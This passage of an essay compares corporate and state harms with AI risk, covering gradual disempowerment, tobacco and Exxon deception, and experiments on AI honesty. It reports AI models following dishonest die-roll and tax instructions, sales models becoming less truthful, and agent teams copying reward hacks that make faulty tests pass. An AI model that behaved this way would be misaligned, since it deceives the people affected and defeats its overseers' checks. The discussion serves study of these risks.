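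In the second part, training produces some systems that try to gain influence. They cooperate while that serves them, but it stops serving them once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from a widespread failure. Christiano expected such systems to end up controlling military force. He put more emphasis on the earlier period, when people could still change course. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

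An obvious objection to the first part of the story is that people already live among companies and governments that pursue crude targets and sometimes cheat to meet them, yet they are far better off than their ancestors who lived without either. Defenders of Christiano reply that pursuing a proxy harder may help at first, then do harm once people have used up the easy, honest ways to improve it. The English waiting-time targets, which brought both real improvement and false reporting, partly fit this pattern.

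### What institutions need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument without assuming that any AI system seeks power or that its abilities suddenly jump. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because none of the systems can run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues consider the unintended influence at least as important, and easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

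You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and because somebody pays you for your own work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, about 60 percent of American output went to pay for labor, and consumer spending equaled about 70 percent of output. If software does the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to make what those workers would have bought.

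Taxes give governments a similar interest in their citizens. Suppose a government collects a third of everything its country produces. Spending $20 billion a year on schools and clinics makes workers 10 percent more productive. If workers would otherwise produce $900 billion a year, the spending adds $90 billion to output and $30 billion to revenue. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for it. But suppose machines take over most production, and people produce only $90 billion. The same schools and clinics now bring in an extra $3 billion, so the government loses $17 billion a year by keeping them open.

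Some evidence for this comes from countries whose governments live mainly on oil money or similar income, which political scientists call rentier states. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to answer less to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have the same effect. Norway is an exception, since it has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth. However, it had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and recruits its army from them.

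Governments also need people to carry out their orders. A ruler can't treat soldiers, police officers or their families too badly, because the soldiers and police could overthrow him or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse to shoot. Automated weapons would remove both limits, and automated surveillance would make it easier to stop a protest before it grew. This seems to be the most serious step in the argument, because elections and property rights offer little protection if nobody will enforce them.

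Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems can keep an ideology going without human believers, it could do more damage before it died out.

Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind a rival with a more automated army. Expecting a profession to disappear can also speed up its automation, because fewer people will spend years training for it and employers will have more reason to automate it.

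The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but this would put more strain on the political system. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it makes people dependent on the state just when the state is becoming less dependent on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that replacing people with software could end. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, and their decisions matter less and less. In the other, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think the second could end in human extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually handing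 over control.

The argument is stronger on the loss of protection than on what happens next. Officials and managers can have other reasons to treat people well, such as law, habit and their own values. Rich countries already support many people who will never work again. But those people vote, and most have relatives whose work the country still needs, so this doesn't show how a state would treat its people if it needed none of them.

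### Who carries out a dishonest order

If people restrain institutions partly by refusing to do wrong, it matters whether the software that replaces them would refuse too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared people and AI models directly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

In one experiment, participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for each point they reported. When people made their own reports, 95 percent were honest. Others had to let a program report for them. Among those who wrote a rule for each number, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. Among those who trained the program by choosing a set of examples, about half did. Another group set a dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

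People apparently cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out what the cheating involves. A board that tells its software to raise profits is likewise giving an instruction that leaves the method unstated.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human and for an AI model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. In the die-roll task, people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans to, but the machines complied much more often. Humans carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest requests and the AI model GPT-4 carried out 93 percent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

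The result was similar in a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. Humans followed 26 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, and GPT-4 followed 61 percent.

Warnings helped, but not reliably. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all of these, but three newer models mostly went on cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. Such a ban has to name the offense in advance, and, as with contracts, the people writing it can't anticipate everything.

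The stakes were a few cents, and the human agents risked only a small bonus by refusing. Employees who could lose their jobs by refusing probably obey more often. The models are also old, and developers have since changed how they train models. Still, the gap between people and software was large in both tasks, and it appeared even when each received instructions written for the other.

### Training software to win

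Software may also become less honest without anyone asking it to, if its owners train it on whatever sells. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small AI models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and another AI model played 20 customers, voters or readers who picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writer on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each version.

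The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives results for the second method. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 percent of its contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
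| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78 deaths.

The largest change El and Zou report is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation. The percentage is so large partly because the starting rate was low: disinformation rose from about two posts in a hundred to five. Llama's posts became more accurate with training. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but won hardly any more customers, so in that case dishonesty doesn't seem to have brought much success. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show that the false claims attracted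 them.

The experiment also has no human comparison, and salespeople on commission exaggerate too. It still suggests that training on customers' choices can weaken the effect of an instruction to be truthful. The harm falls largely on the public, so a company has little reason to check for this effect unless the law holds the company responsible.

### Cheating that spreads

Companies are starting to use teams of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision) that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether misconduct spreads through such teams. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

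Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, and told them that the system would accept code that passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

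Catching the cheats didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as the system hadn't approved the cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent after seeing one that the record marked as accepted.

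Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbors. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents kept quiet, and 12 percent in networks where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 percent of the time.

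Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. In a smaller experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But when the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another team, which Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the result may not extend to every Claude model.

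Vaid's results show that an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group, so an owner who has tested one agent can't assume that a company full of them will be honest. People also copy each other's misconduct, and Vaid based his prediction on research into how they do it, so his results don't show that software is more corruptible than people.

### Shops without human managers

Experiments with die rolls and faulty tests leave out much of what restrains a real firm, such as customers who return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. A few trials have put AI systems in charge of real but very small businesses.

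In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model came fairly close to succeeding but failed in some odd ways. Anthropic reported that a second phase, with newer models and better tools, went better. The same approach did badly in a newsroom, where the AI gave goods away and finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

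Andon Labs, the startup that worked with Anthropic on these trials, then opened full-sized businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive while others handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. The company says there are no human decision-makers, but people still do the physical work, and the AI hires them. For one café, it advertised the job, read the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

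That café opened in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and a manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs thought Mona was losing track of old orders because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

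A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona had taken in $5,700 by mid-May and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. It still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost at least as much as the café earned that day.

Andon Labs also opened a store in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and that somebody had to remind it. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the store was losing money but its staff were satisfied.

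These trials give little evidence of how a large automated company would treat people. Andon Labs built in protections for the staff, and it benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the store except to market the startup. The trials do show that in 2026 an AI system could do most of a manager's individual tasks and still run a café badly, because it couldn't keep track of them over several months.

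### How far replacement has gone

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, introduced a broader test of whether AI agents can do real freelance projects that clients had paid people for. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

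That is more than a sixteenfold increase in 13 months. But a freelance project has a clear brief and an end, while a café manager has to keep track of ongoing needs, such as next week's bread. The index also leaves out physical work, which robots are getting better at, but more slowly. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes a trial in Shanghai in which two of the six robots performed too poorly to be kept in their roles.

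Companies and states still need many people, and the protections that come from being needed mostly remain. The forecast depends on whether AI progress continues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume this progress will be uninterrupted. That assumption could be wrong, but for work done on a computer, a jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year makes it hard to dismiss.

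### Refusal, ownership and votes

One hopeful reply is that developers can train software to refuse dishonest orders and check it far more thoroughly than an employer can check a person. An auditor can give a system the same order ten thousand times, with small variations, and read a record of everything it did. Köbis and colleagues accept that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score in Vaid's experiments suggests reliable refusal is possible, at least in a narrow setting.

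But owners may not want an AI system that refuses orders. Employees decide for themselves what they will refuse to do, whereas an AI system's developer or owner can influence what it refuses. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The law could require AI systems to refuse certain orders, but this would be a weaker check on the government, which writes the law, than on a company.

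Copies are also less likely than people to disagree with one another. Suppose each of a hundred soldiers has a 5 percent chance of refusing a terrible order, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If the soldiers are replaced by a hundred copies of a system that has the same 5 percent chance of refusing, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that at least one refuses is only 5 percent. But if developers get the training right, every copy refuses. Replacing people with copies of one system therefore makes the outcome depend much more on how that system was trained.

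People might also keep control as owners, even if nobody needs their work. Alexander's point about stockholders supports this, and a population that owned the automated economy could be extremely rich. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also have to control the people or machines that manage their property, which the East India Company's directors often failed to do.

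Votes protect more of the population than shares do, because many people own almost nothing. Governments obey election results partly out of principle and partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers might otherwise stop cooperating. Automation removes only the second reason, which is the one that restrains unprincipled governments. Voters are therefore in the strongest position to set rules for automated companies and armies while those institutions still need people.

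Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such rules, including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. They also suggest that governments track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They expect most limits of this kind to be stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind its rivals. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system do what its owner intends wouldn't be enough, they argue, because the owners have reasons to replace people.

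## The harm done by corporations and markets

Companies' products kill millions of people a year, though hardly anyone wants those deaths, including the people who run the companies. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), part of a series on business and health in the medical journal *The Lancet*, attributes 19 million deaths a year to just four kinds of product: tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. Critics therefore think it is too optimistic to assume, as every explanation of why corporations haven't destroyed humanity does, that people can live with them. If corporations do this much damage while they still depend on human staff, customers and courts, they look more like an early case of the argument about AI than a counterexample to it.

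States can use force, and they have caused famines and built nuclear arsenals. Most companies today have to sell people things, so it is less obvious how the pursuit of profit could lead to so many deaths. The tobacco and oil industries left enough documents for courts and historians to find out how.

### Tobacco

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to decide how to respond to growing public concern that smoking was dangerous. Their companies were normally rivals, but they agreed that none would try to win customers by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court that summarizes a federal judge's later findings, treats this meeting as the start of a joint fraud that lasted more than 50 years.

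In January 1954, the cigarette companies published a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to pay for objective research. By then they had documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

For the next four decades the companies maintained that the link between smoking and lung cancer was an open question. They only needed to create doubt, which gave smokers what a senior Philip Morris executive called "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The companies spent more than $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which issued press releases denying that smoking caused disease or that nicotine was addictive. Their lawyers directed research meant to produce favorable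 results. The companies also set up a center for research on indoor air and hid their connection to it, so its influential papers on secondhand smoke appeared to come from outsiders.

The US government sued in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had knowingly defrauded smokers for money. She found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and adjusted nicotine levels to keep people addicted. They had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing they weren't, and had sought out young people as "replacement smokers". The brief comes from one side of the case, but the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that they weren't challenging any of the judge's findings of fact. The appeals court upheld her ruling on liability in all significant respects.

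The companies received a light punishment. Judge Kessler had dismissed the government's claim for smokers' medical costs early on, and an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the government couldn't make the companies hand over their profits from the fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, the amount the industry stood to lose had shrunk sharply well before the verdict. The largest sum in the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, a history of the case, is a $2.75 million penalty that Philip Morris received because eleven of its most senior people had violated an order to preserve documents. Kessler did order the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and to publish corrections. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records that the corrections ran in 2017 and 2018, after years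 of appeals, which was more than 60 years after the original advertisement.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million nonsmokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) estimates that it killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and will kill a billion in the twenty-first if current trends continue. At the present rate, it would kill about 700 million this century, so the estimate of a billion depends on annual deaths rising.

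Very probably nobody in the industry wanted these deaths, since a harmless cigarette that sold equally well would have suited everybody. But the people at the top knew about the danger. Kessler had relied partly on adding together what different employees knew. The appeals court doubted that a company's intent could be established that way, but it didn't have to settle the question, because the evidence showed that chief executives and heads of research had themselves approved statements they knew to be false. This matters for the comparison with AI, because it shows that well-informed people chose to deceive the public. The industry would have resembled a machine with goals that none of its parts shared if each employee had seen only a harmless fragment of the fraud.

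The case also complicates the idea that competition makes companies behave worse, because competition might have informed smokers decades earlier. A cigarette maker could have won customers by telling them the truth about its rivals. The companies took care to prevent this, and the Tobacco Institute's executive committee warned that the whole industry would be vulnerable if any company acted in its own interest, particularly in advertising.

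### Exxon's forecasts

Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about global warming by 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate those warnings were. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, formed in a 1999 merger. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 global temperature forecasts, which the researchers compared with actual temperatures up to 2019.

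Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. If we count each graph or table once, instead of counting its high, low and central scenarios separately, ten of 12 did. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a forecast predicted 0.15°C. Its error is 0.05°C, a quarter of the 0.20°C error from assuming no warming, so it scores 75 percent. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67 percent. Eighteen forecasts from academic and government models of the same period averaged 69 percent, so the company knew about as much as academic and government scientists did.

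Exxon's public statements differed from its internal research. A 1988 internal memo recommended emphasizing how uncertain the science was. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on unproven models or "sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. In a graph that Exxon's managers had received in 1982, the difference was 1.3°C. The company's scientists had also estimated how much carbon people could burn without warming the planet by more than 2°C, and their range was consistent with today's estimates. As far as Supran and colleagues know, the company never told its investors about this limit, which implied that some of its oil and gas might have to stay in the ground.

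Some of the doubt reached legislators. In 2003 Senator James Inhofe argued that the science was far from settled because experts in the 1970s had supposedly predicted an ice age. Exxon's own scientists had sided with the majority of researchers, who expected warming. Inhofe has received $2.3 million in campaign contributions from oil and gas companies, including ExxonMobil, though this doesn't prove the money changed his opinion. Companies also passed up chances to reduce the harm. Gilmore and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's forerunners patented low-emission vehicles as early as 1963, then dropped the work for fear that it would reduce demand for oil or invite regulation.

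ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed alongside that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. ExxonMobil called an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes "inaccurate and preposterous" and described them as activists. The two have indeed supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in oil companies, and given expert input to some of the lawsuits against the industry. According to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a news story reposted by the University of Notre Dame, the company also won a case in New York that accused it of misleading people about climate change.

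The researchers' politics could have affected which public statements they chose to quote, but could hardly have affected the comparison between old graphs and later temperatures, which anyone can repeat. Exxon's point about secrecy is a good one, though, because the company published much of its research where specialists would read it. Its most accurate forecast, with a skill score of 99 percent, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. Unlike the cigarette makers, Exxon didn't hide its science from other scientists, but it told the general public something else.

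### How researchers count the deaths

No death certificate gives "cigarette company" as the cause, so researchers have to infer the number of deaths from a product by comparing groups of people. Take 1,000 people, of whom 250 smoke. Over some period, 4 percent of the nonsmokers and 12 percent of the smokers die of heart disease. That makes 30 deaths in each group, or 60 altogether. If nobody had smoked, and smokers are otherwise like everyone else, 4 percent of all 1,000 people would have died, which is 40. Researchers therefore attribute 20 deaths, a third of the total, to smoking, although they can't tell which 20 of the 30 smokers would have lived. In general, if a fraction p of people use a product that multiplies their risk by R, the share of deaths attributable to it is

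p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

With p = 0.25 and R = 3, this again gives one third.

The method depends on smokers being otherwise like everyone else. They aren't, since they may be poorer or drink more, so researchers try to adjust for such differences. The adjustment is fairly reliable for tobacco, which raises some risks enormously, but less reliable for food, because people who eat badly differ from everyone else in so many other ways.

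Gilmore and colleagues took their figure of 19 million deaths, 34 percent of all deaths, from the Global Burden of Disease, a project that estimates what people die of worldwide. They think the figure is probably too low because it leaves out products such as lead and prescription opioids. Adding together higher estimates for individual products gives 33 million, or 58 percent of all deaths: 11 million from unhealthy diets, 10 million from air pollution due to fossil fuels, 9 million from tobacco and 3 million from alcohol.

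The higher total has two weaknesses. First, many deaths have more than one cause, and adding up the deaths from each cause counts them more than once. For example, if 60 percent of the deaths from a lung disease wouldn't have happened without smoking, and 50 percent wouldn't have happened without dirty air, adding the two gives an impossible 110 percent. If the two causes act independently, removing both would prevent 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 percent. Second, the diet figure covers bad diets of every kind, including those with too little fruit, which are hard to blame on companies.

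Even the tobacco estimate varies. WHO's figure of just over 7 million deaths comes from the 2023 edition of the Global Burden of Disease, while Gilmore and colleagues' 9 million comes from earlier work by the same project. Deaths probably haven't fallen by nearly two million in a few years, so most of the gap likely reflects changes in method.

It is harder to decide what to compare the present with. For tobacco, the alternative is simply that people don't smoke. A world without fossil fuels would have had cleaner air, but for most of the last century it would also have had far less electricity, fertilizer and transport, and some people would have died for lack of them. The air-pollution estimate does not account for those deaths. This objection applies less to the fuel people burn now than to the fuel they burned in the past, because clean energy is getting cheaper.

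Companies did not cause every death from their products. People smoked long before there were cigarette companies. The Chinese government owns the world's largest cigarette maker, and other governments own many of the biggest oil producers. Gilmore and colleagues count state-owned firms as commercial, which is reasonable for their purpose, but their total therefore partly reflects what states do. The number of people who would have lived if companies had sold the same products honestly and accepted regulation must be smaller than 19 million. For tobacco alone it could still be in the millions, given how long the deception lasted and how many people became addicted during it.

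### The benefits

Gilmore and colleagues accept that companies make many things that are good for health, or even essential to it, but they aim to explain the harm. Anyone judging what misaligned optimizers do to the world has to consider both the benefits and the harm.

The best-known estimate of the benefits is from the economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 he used figures on American profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 to calculate that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. He estimated that they initially capture around 7 percent of the gains, and that this share shrinks by roughly a fifth each year as others copy them. If a new manufacturing process saves $100 a year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, and never collects more than $35 in total. The rest goes mostly to customers as lower prices, for as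 long as the process remains useful.

Nordhaus's data pose a serious problem for the view that companies prove narrow goals lead to disaster. The companies he studied sought profit, and nearly all of the value they created was, from their point of view, a side effect. They would have kept more of it if they could. Customers gained because they could refuse a bad deal and rivals could copy a good idea. So a narrow goal can produce enormous benefits for other people under the right conditions.

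Nordhaus's estimate doesn't subtract harm, however. It counts a machine that makes cigarettes more cheaply as a gain to smokers, and it leaves out smoke and carbon dioxide because nobody pays for them. Nor can the benefits of one industry excuse the harm of another. Drug companies have saved many lives, but according to Gilmore and colleagues, Merck misrepresented the results of a large trial of its anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx, which began in 1999, to hide the danger to the heart. Thousands of patients had avoidable heart attacks or similar events. Merck could have sold useful medicines without hiding this danger.

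The benefits of corporations and markets count heavily against the claim that any powerful system with the wrong goal makes the world worse. They don't count against the weaker claim that such a system will sometimes knowingly do serious harm and then conceal it, and the tobacco industry is a very clear example of this.

### Choices, prices and goals

Demand matters, and defenders of these industries often say that customers chose the products. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, told AFP that the world couldn't solve climate change by telling ExxonMobil to stop producing fossil fuels, because people, industries and cities use them (The Journal, 2023). But a commuter's decision to keep driving is very weak evidence of how much warming she would accept if everyone had to decide together, because she would lose all the convenience of her car by giving it up and make no noticeable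 difference to the climate.

The defense also fails for tobacco, even though smokers bear most of the consequences of their own choice. WHO reports that more than 60 percent of smokers in the countries surveyed intend to quit, and Kessler found that most new smokers were under 18. A person who starts at 16, relying on false information, and spends the next 40 years trying to stop has not made the kind of choice the defense depends on. The defense is stronger for adults who take up smoking today, because graphic warnings now cover 62 percent of the world's population and some people who understand the risk smoke anyway.

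Economists would usually describe the rest of the harm as externalities, which governments can correct by making companies pay for them. A tax on smoke would work on the steel mill described earlier without changing the mill's objective. The term "externality" fits fossil fuels well but covers less than a quarter of tobacco deaths, because the other victims bought the cigarettes themselves. Taxes still work for tobacco, and WHO calls them the most cost-effective way to reduce smoking.

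If prices can fix the problem, the trouble seems to lie in the rules and not in the companies' goals. *The Pitfalls of Ascribing Moral Agency to Corporations* takes roughly this view, arguing against treating companies as moral agents and attributing the rise in chronic disease to an economic system that puts wealth ahead of health. On this account, blaming a cigarette company for pursuing profit distracts from the governments that allow it.

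But companies help decide the rules. Only 41 countries, with 12 percent of the world's people, tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends, although economists have understood the remedy for about a century. If a tax would cost the cigarette industry $1 billion a year, the industry could spend $600 million fighting it, roughly the Tobacco Institute's budget over its whole existence, and break even by delaying the tax a little over seven months. Influence can be much cheaper in poor countries. Gilmore and colleagues report that British American Tobacco once paid as little as $3,000 to change legislation in Burundi.

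The harm is an externality that law could price but often doesn't, partly because companies resist correction that would interfere with their goals. A company that cared even slightly about its customers' lives would not have spent decades disputing the evidence that it was killing them. This resistance is the strongest support that corporate harm gives to the argument about AI, because it is a case of a capable system using its abilities on the people who are supposed to correct it.

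Grace would accept some of this. She notes that even very bad people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interest, and that society relies heavily on this. Incentives can keep a system safe without giving it good goals. She also suspects that incentives work on a narrower range of goals as a system becomes more capable. The tobacco companies were capable enough to resist incentives for half a century, but not to avoid them entirely.

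### Where the harm stops

Gilmore and colleagues think harm and corporate power reinforce each other. Companies keep the profits from harmful products while governments and families pay for the illness, so companies have more money to spend on influence and those who might restrain them have less money to do so. Tax avoidance makes this worse. Gilmore and colleagues cite an estimate that countries lose the equivalent of 9.2 percent of their health budgets to tax havens each year, and that for poorer countries the figure is more than half.

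The loop is plausible, but something must oppose it, or tobacco companies would have grown steadily harder to regulate since 1954. Instead, 182 countries have joined a tobacco treaty, and more than a third of the world's population lives under comprehensive smoke-free laws. Life expectancy worldwide has risen by more than 20 years since 1950, while multinational companies became so large. Size is also a poor guide to harm. Apple is far bigger than any cigarette maker, and Gilmore and colleagues' criticism of it is that it made huge profits from technology the US government had developed. Harm seems to depend more on a company's product, and on whether its victims can make it pay for the damage, than on its power.

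A company may lose little revenue when its product kills customers decades after they start buying it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says that tobacco kills up to half of lifetime users and shortens the average smoker's life by at least ten years. Suppose someone starts smoking at 17, spends $1,000 a year on cigarettes and dies at 65 instead of 75. If the company discounts future income by 10 percent a year, the 48 years of spending are worth about $9,900 to it when the customer starts. The ten lost years would have added about $63, or less than 1 percent, which the company can easily make up with a new teenage customer.

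The calculation would be very different for a product that killed people within a week, because customers would stop buying it, relatives would sue, and the police would arrest the managers. Self-interest does much less to prevent slow harm, or harm that a company shares with everyone else. A firm that owns a thousandth of the world's property would bear roughly a thousandth of the damage that its oil does to property, but keep all of the profit.

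Grace argues that a system needs long-term goals before it has a reason to seize control of everything, since someone who only wants to win her current chess game has no use for an empire. The tobacco industry's short-term goals made it more dangerous to its customers, because it gave little weight to what would happen to them in 40 years. But those goals are consistent with Grace's point about takeovers. Cigarette companies wanted to sell cigarettes this year and next, and as far as anyone knows, they never planned to do without governments or the public.

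A company's need for customers also limits the harm it can do, however patient or impatient it is. A cigarette maker can profit while its product kills half of its most loyal customers, but only if new customers replace them. An oil company needs drivers, factories and airlines to buy its fuel. Tobacco kills fewer than one person in a thousand each year, and expanding the same business could not cause extinction, because the income would run out first. The AI systems that people fear most would not need customers, so this limit wouldn't apply to them.

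Critics who call the premise too rosy are therefore right that people shouldn't find corporations reassuring. If misaligned AI did only as much damage as the cigarette industry, it would still be one of the worst things that ever happened. But this doesn't refute Grace, who claimed only that people don't generally think companies will end the world. The tobacco and oil documents make it more plausible that a system with a narrow goal will harm people and mislead those who try to stop it, but they give no reason to think that it would win. The cigarette makers had money, excellent lawyers and a long head start, and they still ended up paying for advertisements that told the public what they had done.

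## What can be inferred from survival so far

Companies and states have killed millions of people, but none has ended humanity. This is evidence against the fear of powerful optimizers, but it is weak evidence if humanity would probably have survived this long even if the fear were justified.

### A constant risk

If institutions have a fixed chance r of ending humanity in any given year, humanity's chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

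| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 80 years | Chance of surviving 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | almost zero |
| 1% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% |

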